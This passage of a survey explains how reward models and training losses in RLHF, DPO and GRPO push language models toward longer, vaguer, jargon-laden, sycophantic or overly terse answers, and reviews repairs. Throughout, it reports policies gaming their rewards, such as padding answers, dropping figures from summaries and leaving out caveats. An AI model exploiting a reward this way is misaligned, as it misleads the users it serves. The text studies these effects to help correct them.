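Within the first tenth of a pass through the HH data, ordinary DPO's answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's, and its win rate had already peaked. After that, only length and divergence from the starting model kept growing. With the length penalty, length hardly changed and the win rate rose throughout two passes. The final model trained with the penalty beat the ordinary one with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for length and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

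### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Removing the length bias doesn't remove overoptimisation, however. In their scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using seven values of β and three methods that learn directly from labelled pairs. Besides DPO, they tested IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between winner and loser, and SLiC, which stops widening the margin once it is large enough. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score.

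Under all three methods, the win rate rose with divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but their formula for best-of-N, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once. IPO was the method least prone to overoptimisation.

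Length regularisation changed the curve for the 2.8-billion-parameter model but did not remove the fall, and may have made it worse. At low divergence, the regularised model did worse than the ordinary one. This is somewhat at odds with the steady improvement Park and colleagues saw on HH, although that result came from a single setting on a different dataset. Length seems to be the easiest error in the labels to exploit, and a policy that can't exploit it can still exploit others.

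Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the implicit reward a linear function of length could explain. Length explained more for the smallest model, and more for every model when the KL budget was tight. When a model can change only a little, length makes up a larger share of the change, even though a tight budget also keeps answers shorter. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that ordinary DPO lengthens answers at the very start of training.

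### When the loss does the lengthening

Answers can also grow when the reward takes no account of length. Most of the evidence comes from training on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO gives each answer an advantage A, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It applies this advantage to every token, then averages over the tokens in the answer. Leaving out clipping, an answer y with L tokens contributes

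(A / L) × ∇ log π(y)

to the update, where ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make the whole answer more likely. Averaging over tokens thus has the same effect as dividing the answer's advantage by its length.

Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so that correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. The weights are then:

| | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
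|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.01 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong answer | −0.01 | −0.0025 |

Training penalises the short wrong answer four times as heavily as the long one, so wrong answers gradually get longer. Among correct answers, it favours the short one. The reward itself does not depend on length, since every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0.

The table doesn't show how the average length of all answers changes. If short and long answers are correct equally often, the weights within each group add up to zero, and the net effect depends on the proportion of correct answers. When most answers are wrong, the drift towards long wrong answers should dominate, and when most are correct, answers should get shorter.

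Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with both versions. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, answer length levelled off, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. But Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much hard and easy questions count, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

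PPO's published objective does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, some of which are older than GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that correcting this effect makes the updates noisier. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object to a common alternative, which averages over all the tokens in the group at once. If the correct answers average 100 tokens and the wrong ones 400, the wrong answers have four times the influence on the update. Huang, Zeng and colleagues instead average separately over the tokens of correct and wrong answers, then weight the two averages by the number of answers in each set.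 In their tests, neither of the two older methods was consistently better. When two models were trained on the same problems, averaging within each answer reached the higher peak accuracy for one and averaging over the group did so for the other, by less than one percentage point in each case.

### Telling the two causes apart

The most direct test is to keep the reward and data the same and change only how the loss is averaged. If answers stop growing, the loss was responsible, and if they grow as before, the reward is the more likely cause. A developer can also test the reward without training a policy, by scoring answers with the same content at different lengths. Best-of-N sampling involves no training loss, so if it picks longer answers than the model usually writes, the score must favour length or something that goes with it.

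A third sign is which answers grow. A reward that favours length gives long answers above-average scores, whereas averaging within each answer lengthens those that score below average. A length gap between wrong and correct answers is not enough evidence, because wrong answers are often longer before training, perhaps because hard problems take more steps. On 100 school mathematics problems in *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers averaged 281 tokens before training and 295 after early GRPO training, while correct answers stayed at an average of 212. The change is in the expected direction, but it is small and comes from few problems.

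By these tests, the length bias in preference training can't come only from the loss. Singhal and colleagues found the correlation between score and length in samples from a model not yet trained with PPO. DPO also lengthens answers, even though its loss uses the probability of the whole answer and doesn't divide by length. It is harder to tell how much of the growth under PPO comes from the loss, because Singhal and colleagues' changes to PPO did not alter the averaging rule.

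Both causes can operate in one training run. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads images and text, and changed only the loss. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. They attribute the shortening to GSPO's clipping, which removes more wrong answers than correct ones from the update, so the preference for short correct answers dominates. When they kept GSPO and added harder mathematics problems to the training data, answers grew longer again because the new problems rewarded longer reasoning.

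Multiplying each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length, raised the average answer of a 7-billion-parameter text model from 2,611 tokens with GSPO to 3,940. The extra length was useful in this case, as accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 71% to 78.4%.

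## Complexity, jargon and vagueness as rewarded attributes

Researchers have studied length more than any other rewarded attribute, partly because it is easy to count. But a reward model may also give higher scores to answers that sound expert, use technical terms or touch on many points without committing to any. Real answers often combine several of these attributes, so it is hard to tell which one raised the score. The table gives six answers to how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk.

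| Manner | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Boil a large egg for six minutes. |
| Longer | Boil a large egg for six minutes, then hold it under the cold tap for a minute to stop the cooking. |
| Verbose | Many people enjoy a soft yolk. To get a soft yolk, you will need to boil your egg, and for a large egg the boiling time you need is six minutes. |
| Complex | Heat travels inwards from the shell, so the white sets before the yolk. In a large egg, six minutes is enough to set the white but not the yolk. A smaller egg needs less time because the heat has less far to go. |
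| Jargon | Immerse a large egg at 100 °C for 360 seconds to coagulate the albumen without gelation of the vitellus. |
| Vague | The right time depends on several factors, including the egg, your equipment and how you like your yolk. |

The longer answer adds a useful step, while the verbose one adds only words. The complex answer explains a mechanism in everyday language, and the jargon answer puts a simple instruction into technical terms. The vague answer is true but leaves out how long to boil the egg.

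### Rating each attribute separately

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) studied what makes people find an answer helpful. A 43-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. Around 200 annotators in the United States rated the answers individually, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The dataset has 37,120 rated answers.

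Annotators rated verbosity relative to what the prompt required. Under their guidelines, a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while an answer that also restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. Two answers of equal length can get different ratings if their prompts differ. But the highest rating covers both repetition and "rich and insightful detail", so it does not distinguish padding from useful additions.

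The complexity scale runs from language a child can follow to language an expert would write. The paper describes complexity as intellectual depth, but the guidelines mostly concern vocabulary and sentence structure. Annotators who followed them would probably rate the jargon-filled answer about the egg as more complex than the explanation of how heat travels.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with at least three annotators per answer. Its answers came mostly from stronger models and were, on average, about three times as long as those in the first dataset. The table shows how strongly each attribute correlated with helpfulness in the two datasets.

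| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Number of characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In the newer data, helpfulness had almost no relation to verbosity and only a weak one to complexity. The guidelines may have contributed to this. In one of their worked examples, where the prompt calls for a yes or no, the answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3. Annotators also agreed much less about complexity than about helpfulness (0.43 against 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), and noisy ratings make a correlation look weaker. The correlations pool answers to different prompts, so they can't show whether making a particular answer more complex would make it more or less helpful.

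### Turning complexity and verbosity up

Developers can also use ratings like these to train a model to produce a requested level of an attribute. Wang, Dong and colleagues first trained a model to predict the ratings and used it to label an existing set of conversations. They then trained Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, to write each answer given its prompt and ratings. A user of the resulting model can ask for low complexity and high verbosity, for example.

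When the researchers turned verbosity up, the average answer grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning complexity up raised the reading grade, measured in years of American schooling, from 8.5 to 9.1. The model described gravity at low complexity as the force that keeps the planets in orbit and causes the tides, and at high complexity as a result of the curvature of spacetime.

The reading grade comes from the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

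0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

About one and a half extra words per sentence would raise the grade by 0.6. The formula also doesn't account for curved spacetime being a harder idea than the tides. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) cites earlier findings that Flesch-Kincaid scores are an unreliable measure of complexity. It separately measures the share of unfamiliar words, the amount of information and the length, although the first two followed similar trends to the Flesch-Kincaid scores. The demonstration is therefore strong evidence that a model can vary the length of its answers on request, but weaker evidence that it can vary their complexity.

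Wang, Dong and colleagues also trained versions of the model without some of the ratings. Leaving out correctness raised the reading grade from 8.7 to 9.0, the highest of any version, and lowered the score on MT-Bench from 7.54 to 6.92. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. They see a risk that models will learn to write complex-sounding answers with little basis in fact. The evidence for this is weak, because the reading grade changed little and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell only from 0.561 to 0.547.

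### Combining the ratings into one score

A reward model that predicts five ratings needs a rule for combining them before it can rank answers. *HelpSteer2* describes two such models, one trained on Llama 3 70B and one on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. The researchers searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They chose a simpler rule when they used the 70B model to train chat models.

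| Weight on | 70B, RewardBench | 340B, RewardBench | 70B, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0 |

(The paper prints the 0.30 as "0, 3", presumably a typing error.)

Both RewardBench rules give verbosity a negative weight, so padding lowers the score if the other ratings stay the same. But the weight on complexity is positive and larger, so an answer rated one point higher on both scores about 0.15 higher overall. A policy trained on this score could therefore still raise its score by padding answers with technical language.

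These weights are the ones that best separated winners from losers on one benchmark, not a measure of how much people value each attribute. The negative weight on verbosity applies on top of the helpfulness rating, which may already reflect what annotators thought of the answer's length.

The training rule gives no weight to complexity or verbosity. PPO with this rule left the average MT-Bench answer at about 1,500 characters, almost the same as before training, whereas PPO more than doubled the length of answers on WebGPT. The run lasted only 64 steps and began from a model whose answers were already fairly long, so the separate ratings may not fully explain why length barely changed.

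### Isolating an attribute by rewriting

If a reward model gives higher scores to answers with more jargon, the jargon itself may raise the score, or people who use jargon may be right more often. To separate these explanations, researchers need pairs of answers that differ only in jargon. A language model can produce such pairs by rewriting answers, but it tends to change other things too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one to begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one case, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which looks like a two-point penalty for starting with a vowel.

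Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, in the opposite direction, and compare the two rewrites. In this case, the second rewrite began with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. For an answer y that has the attribute, the effect is

R(add(remove(y))) − R(remove(y))

where R is the reward, and "remove" and "add" are the two rewrites. For an answer without the attribute, it is R(add(y)) − R(remove(add(y))). The method gives correct averages if two conditions hold. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, and they must affect the reward equally whether or not the answer has the attribute.

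When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, the effects of length and complexity were much smaller than simple comparisons suggested. They argue that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of those comparisons. This is a fair objection to the correlations between score and length in earlier sections, because the answers compared there also differed in content. It doesn't undermine the finding that answers grow longer during training, since they can do so when training rewards something that merely accompanies length.

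### What reward models and people choose

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare reward models' choices with people's. It tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

The researchers used 100 questions for each attribute. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, and for vagueness they used mostly human-written questions about language processing research. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to strengthen the attribute, then rewrote that version to weaken it again. The two rewrites formed a pair.

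Three people voted on each pair, and the majority decided. Online participants voted on four of the attributes. The researchers voted on vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise, so those votes came from people who knew the hypothesis. Two measures summarise the results:

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[s′ᵢ > sᵢ]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[s′ᵢ > sᵢ] − hᵢ |

For pair i, s′ᵢ is the model's score for the version with the stronger attribute, and sᵢ is its score for the other version. The term 1[s′ᵢ > sᵢ] equals 1 if s′ᵢ is higher and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ equals 1 if most people preferred the version with the stronger attribute. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores that version higher, and miscalibration is the share in which its ranking differs from the majority's preference. The ideal skew is the share of pairs in which most people preferred that version, which need not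 be 50%.

The study covered four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, an open collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. It also covered the chat models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which acted as judges.

On average, the reward models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the vaguer version in about 61%, also far more often than people. They picked the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which is close to chance, while people picked it in only 20.9%. The judging models differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also picked the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

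Miscalibration for the reward models averaged 39.4%. It exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was only about 15% for structure. To interpret these figures, we need to know how often two unrelated sets of choices would disagree. If the reward models picked the jargon version 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%, with no connection between their choices, they would disagree on

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 49%

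of pairs. On jargon, then, the reward models agreed with people no more often than chance. The same calculation for structure, with both rates at 89.5%, gives 19%. Most of the good result for structure therefore comes from reward models and people both picking the structured version nearly every time.

### How far the rewritten pairs can be trusted

After removing ties and split votes, Bharadwaj and colleagues had only 85 to 98 pairs per attribute, so each rate has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The gaps of about 26 points for length and jargon are too large to be chance, but a difference of a few points could be. The four reward models also learned from the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence that other reward models behave this way.

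A more serious problem is that a rewrite meant to change one attribute may also change others. To make an answer vaguer, GPT-4o had to write an overview that "sounds comprehensive", and to reverse this it had to explain one aspect in depth. In the published example, the vague version covers eight topics under separate headings, while the specific version is ordinary prose. These reward models strongly favour structured answers, so the headings may explain part of their apparent preference for vagueness. Double rewriting doesn't remove this effect, because only one direction of rewriting adds the headings.

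The result for the length pairs is about verbosity, because GPT-4o had to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which left little to add except padding. People disliked these longer versions, but they may still prefer longer answers that contain more information.

The published instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing sycophancy, apparently by mistake. The mistake may be only in the appendix, because people chose the structured version so consistently that the two versions probably did differ in structure.

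### Tracing the preference to the labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork to find out whether the reward models had learned these preferences from their training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4%. Yet people rejected jargon in about four out of five of the rewritten pairs. This may be because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, whereas the rewriting added only the jargon.

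Optimisation can enlarge these imbalances, as it does for length. In the earlier example with two otherwise equal answers and β at 0.1, a 54.4% preference for jargon would lead the optimal policy to give the jargon answer 85% of the time, and a 65.5% preference for structure would lead it to give the structured answer more than 99% of the time.

On the rewritten pairs, the attributes' average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the attributes as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. The difference in sign matters more, because disagreement among voters could shrink a positive correlation towards zero but would not make it negative.

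Simple imbalance in the data can't explain why the reward models preferred longer and vaguer versions. People's later votes went against those versions, and the correlations for length and vagueness in the Skywork labels were close to those in the votes.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) offer a possible partial explanation in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same with a second dataset of human preferences. For each pair of answers, they compared the model's average probability of choosing correctly with and without the pair in the training data. A large difference means the model had to memorise the pair.

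The reward model could usually predict when people would choose the longer or more complex answer without having trained on the pair, but it often had to memorise their choices of shorter or simpler ones. Among the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, many of the chosen answers were brief, and some were a single word. A reward model can therefore fit labels that favour short answers and still score long, complex ones higher on new prompts. Verhoeven and colleagues include length in their nine measures of complexity, so their results can't separate the two. They present these results as associations, not causes.

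### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They selected Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed a given attribute and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The preferred answer stayed the same, so the reward model would learn to associate the attribute with rejected answers. They made between 500 and 1,000 of these counterfactual pairs for each attribute and trained the reward models further on each set in turn. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary conversations.

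Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
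| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models picked the longer version less often but became little better at predicting which longer answers people would like, as we would expect if they had learned to score longer answers lower in general. For structure, they had already picked lists as often as people did, so pushing them away from lists could hardly help.

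Training on length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar results. The reward models then picked the longer version 45.2% of the time, the jargon version about 23% and the vaguer version 38.5%, and their RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

GPT-4o added the attributes to both the training pairs and the test pairs, using the same instructions. The reward models may therefore have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon or vagueness, which would help less with jargon from other sources. The study also did not train a chat model against the corrected reward models, so it does not show how much the answers would improve.

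### Lists, emojis and turns of phrase

Zhang and colleagues, cited by Bharadwaj and colleagues, found that preference models commonly favour lists, emojis and other stylistic markers, and that training easily amplifies these preferences. Whether this is a fault depends partly on the reader and the question. People in the rewriting experiment liked structured answers as much as the reward models did, but a list is a poor way to present an argument whose steps depend on one another.

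Even a single phrase can affect the score. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines "rather than", which had become about seven times as common in language-processing papers as it was in 2019. In the HelpSteer2 comparisons, a response containing the phrase had 37% higher odds of winning than one of equal length without it. The odds were 24% higher in HelpSteer3, a later dataset also labelled by people.

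Four reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family scored 424 sentences from papers, each in three versions: the original, one without its "rather than" clause, and one with that clause replaced by a clause of the same length that drew no contrast. All four models scored the original highest on average. The replacement clause produced much of the same gain over the shortened version, which suggests that the models were partly rewarding extra text. The original still beat the replacement in about 70% of cases, but the two clauses also differed in content, so the contrast itself may not explain the higher score.

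Such a preference doesn't always reach the trained model. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open chat model, write papers from the same titles and abstracts. The phrase was no more common after preference training than before, but the papers were short and contained few examples of it.

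## When the reward favours answers that are too short

Most of the rewards described so far favoured extra text, but the training objective does not inherently favour length. If the score falls as answers get longer, the optimal policy produces short answers more often. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, saw a single training method lead to both longer and shorter answers.

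### One method, opposite directions

They trained policies with PPO and a KL penalty on three tasks, each with its own reward.

| Task | What the reward model learned from | What changed in training |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts | Human choices between summaries | Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post |
| Helpfulness, replies from an assistant | Human choices between replies | About half the replies contained lists |
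| XSum, summaries of news articles | Labels for whether one text follows from another | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

On TL;DR, training enlarged a slight preference for longer summaries, as in earlier sections. But a simple imbalance in the labels can't explain why the share of replies with lists rose to 50%. About 8% of the replies in the helpfulness data contained lists, and the share was similar for preferred and rejected replies. The policy presumably began near 8% too, because it had first learned to imitate the preferred replies.

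The XSum reward model scored only whether the article supported the summary. Training against it quickly made summaries shorter and removed figures from them. Both summary tasks started from T5-large and used PPO. The texts and the strength of the KL penalty differed, but a KL penalty only keeps a policy near its starting point, so it is unlikely to explain why summaries shrank in one task and grew in the other. The reward is the most likely cause.

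### Why five reward models did no better than one

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are combined, would prevent reward hacking. They pretrained T5 from scratch five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes. Each ensemble combined the scores of five models, for example by taking the mean, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score when the models disagree.

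The reward models did disagree about many answers. On held-out TL;DR comparisons, the largest ones were almost equally accurate, at about 71%. But when two of them with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one only 40% of the time. Combining them helped with errors of this sort. With a single reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries, the choice beat the starting policy's summary 85% of the time, and with five separately pretrained models it did so 90% of the time. (The judge was a larger reward model that had learned from the same data.)

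Combining the members' scores did not fix the errors involving lists, long summaries and missing numbers, because the members agreed about them. Suppose each member's score is the true quality plus an error that all members share and an error of its own. Averaging five scores cuts the variance of the individual errors to a fifth if they are independent, but leaves the shared error unchanged. Subtracting the standard deviation doesn't help either, because a shared error produces no disagreement.

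Training also moves the policy towards answers where errors shared across the ensemble matter more. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but are overconfident about examples far from their training data. Once a policy writes summaries twice as long as before, every member may apply the same rule about length to texts unlike any it was trained on. The researchers suggest that ensembles brought only small gains on XSum because short summaries are a simple strategy that every member rewards.

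### Why saying less is safe

One of the XSum articles reports that the former footballer Sam Sodje, 37, and three of his brothers denied charity fraud at the Old Bailey. A summary that gives his age, the number of brothers and the name of the court could get any of them wrong. The summary "A former footballer has appeared in court" leaves out all three details, and the article fully supports it.

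A summary follows from an article only if every claim in it does, so adding a claim never raises the chance that the whole summary is supported. If each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a summary with five claims is fully supported 59% of the time and one with ten claims 35% of the time. The reward gives no credit for covering the article, so deleting a claim can only help.

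Rewards that count claims one by one can also favour short answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, note that an answer with one correct fact and no errors has the same precision as an answer with fifty, but is far easier to write. They report that training for factuality alone made answers much shorter and less detailed. The problem also arises in DPO, because removing false statements shortens an answer. The more factual answer in a pair therefore tends to be the shorter one, and the policy learns to write less. To prevent this, the researchers used only pairs of answers with similar lengths.

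A small change to the precision formula can reverse the incentive to write short answers. With F correct claims out of T, precision is F/T, but Chen and colleagues used F/(T + 1) in their main experiments to avoid dividing by zero. Under this version, an answer whose only claim is correct scores 0.5, while one with 30 correct claims out of 40 scores 0.73. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward alone, its answers had an average of 30.0 correct claims, up from 23.5 in the original model, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.1. They did not run the two formulas side by side, so the only evidence that the added 1 kept the answers from becoming very short is the arithmetic.

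A GPT-4o judge preferred these fuller answers to the original model's answers only 43.5% of the time, because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct statements about immigration law.

### Accuracy rewards and missing explanations

Answers can also shrink when the model is rewarded for correctness. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that takes images and text as input, on about 21,000 questions. A rule-based checker scored questions with a definite answer, such as geometry problems, and a reward model scored the open-ended ones. The accuracy reward rose during training, but the answers got steadily shorter and many became incomplete or simplistic.

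The checker gives no credit for explanation or brevity, so the loss may also have contributed to the short answers. Averaging the loss over the tokens in each answer favours short correct answers, as the section on optimisation explained. Gulhane and Indurthi did not separate the effects of the checker and the loss.

One remedy compares answers to the same question. A wrong answer loses reward if it is shorter than the shortest correct one, in proportion to the shortfall and up to a cap. If the correct answers in a group have 120 and 200 tokens, a wrong answer of 40 tokens is 80 tokens short and is penalised, while a wrong answer of 150 tokens is not. This kept answers from shrinking, but the effect on accuracy was mixed. The score on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, rose from 41.9 to 44.5, and the score on one other test rose slightly, but scores on three others fell and the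 average of the five did not change. The penalty also becomes weaker if the correct answers get shorter, because the minimum length falls with them.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation* describes a more extreme case.

In this 2025 study, models labelled content as true or false for a given policy question and explained why, but the reward checked only the label. Over training, the explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were meaningless. The researchers responded by changing how the loss handles length, so they evidently thought the loss contributed here too.

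### Reward models that prefer a short wrong answer

Learned reward models can favour brevity even when nobody has added a penalty for length. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalise padded mathematics answers. For each school-level problem, they had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model make 100 attempts, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution at two to three times the length, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

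| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa scored about 50% on concise solutions, which is what guessing would give, so its 83.7% reflects the length of the solutions, not their mathematical correctness. The AllenAI model could distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, but padding lowered its accuracy to near chance.

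The reward wrongly scores an incorrect solution above a correct one because it is shorter, though scoring a padded solution below a concise one is reasonable. A small model wrote the padded versions, and mistakes it introduced while adding text may account for part of the drop.

### How curation can overshoot

Fein and colleagues suspect that the newer models' developers overcorrected for verbosity when they curated their data. The evidence is circumstantial, because the researchers did not train the same reward model with and without that curation. But a simple calculation shows how such a correction could go too far.

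Balancing preference data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often corrects length bias exactly only if bias caused the whole imbalance. Suppose longer answers win 60% of pairs, and only because they are better. A developer who mistakes this for bias balances the data by discarding a third of the pairs that the longer answer won. For any given difference in quality, this reduces the odds of the longer answer winning to two-thirds of what they were. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that measures quality perfectly can fit the remaining labels only by adding ln(2/3), or about −0.41, to the longer answer's score. It then gives the shorter of two equally good answers a 60% chance of winning.

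The AllenAI and Skywork teams may have curated their data in other ways. Still, Singhal and colleagues' length balancing on Stack fits this account, since it left the reward model slightly favouring shorter answers. The shorter answers won more often there, so this preference is not always harmful.

A reward model that penalises padded mathematics will not necessarily shorten answers in conversation either. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chat prompts using the Skywork Llama reward model from the table. With standard GRPO, its average answer on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GRPO's averaging may have added to the growth, but the reward model's penalty on padded mathematics did not prevent it. One possible reason is that longer chat answers often add content, unlike padded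 mathematical solutions.

Fein and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own measurements on chat prompts. Among 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the Skywork Llama model's scores rose slightly with length (average correlation 0.13), while the AllenAI model's scores fell slightly (−0.06). The AllenAI model therefore favoured shorter answers in both settings, though only weakly in chat.

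### The penalty on expressed uncertainty

A reward model can also discourage a useful part of an answer, such as a statement of doubt. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When only the correct answer included the hedge, the reward models scored it above an incorrect answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

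The hedged sentence is longer, so a bias against length could explain part of the penalty. It can't explain all of it, because DeBERTa scored long solutions higher and still penalised the hedge.

On the mathematics questions, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged wrong answer above the confident wrong answer less than 1% of the time, even though hedging a wrong answer should help by warning the reader. A policy trained on such scores could learn to leave out caveats whether or not it is likely to be right. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

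### Removing a direction from the activations

Their repair changes the reward model's internal state without retraining it. Just before the final layer, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues average h over the padded correct solutions, subtract the average over the concise ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that separates padded from concise solutions. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

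h′ = h − (p · h) p

The final layer computes the score from h′ instead of h. In an invented example where h has two numbers, a padded solution has h = (4, 2) and a concise one has (1, 2). The final layer multiplies the first number by −0.5 and the second by 1, then adds the results, so the solutions score 0 and 1.5. The direction p is (1, 0), and removing it turns both states into (0, 2). Both solutions then score 2, because they differed only along p.

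The table shows the accuracies after the repair.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The AllenAI model recovered 19 of the 25 points it had lost to padding, while the Skywork Llama model's gain was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise solutions barely changed for any of the newer models. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded solutions fell to about chance, as expected, since that accuracy had come from length. A similar repair for hedging, which used a direction that separates hedged from direct answers, cut the average penalty from 22.6 points to nearly zero.

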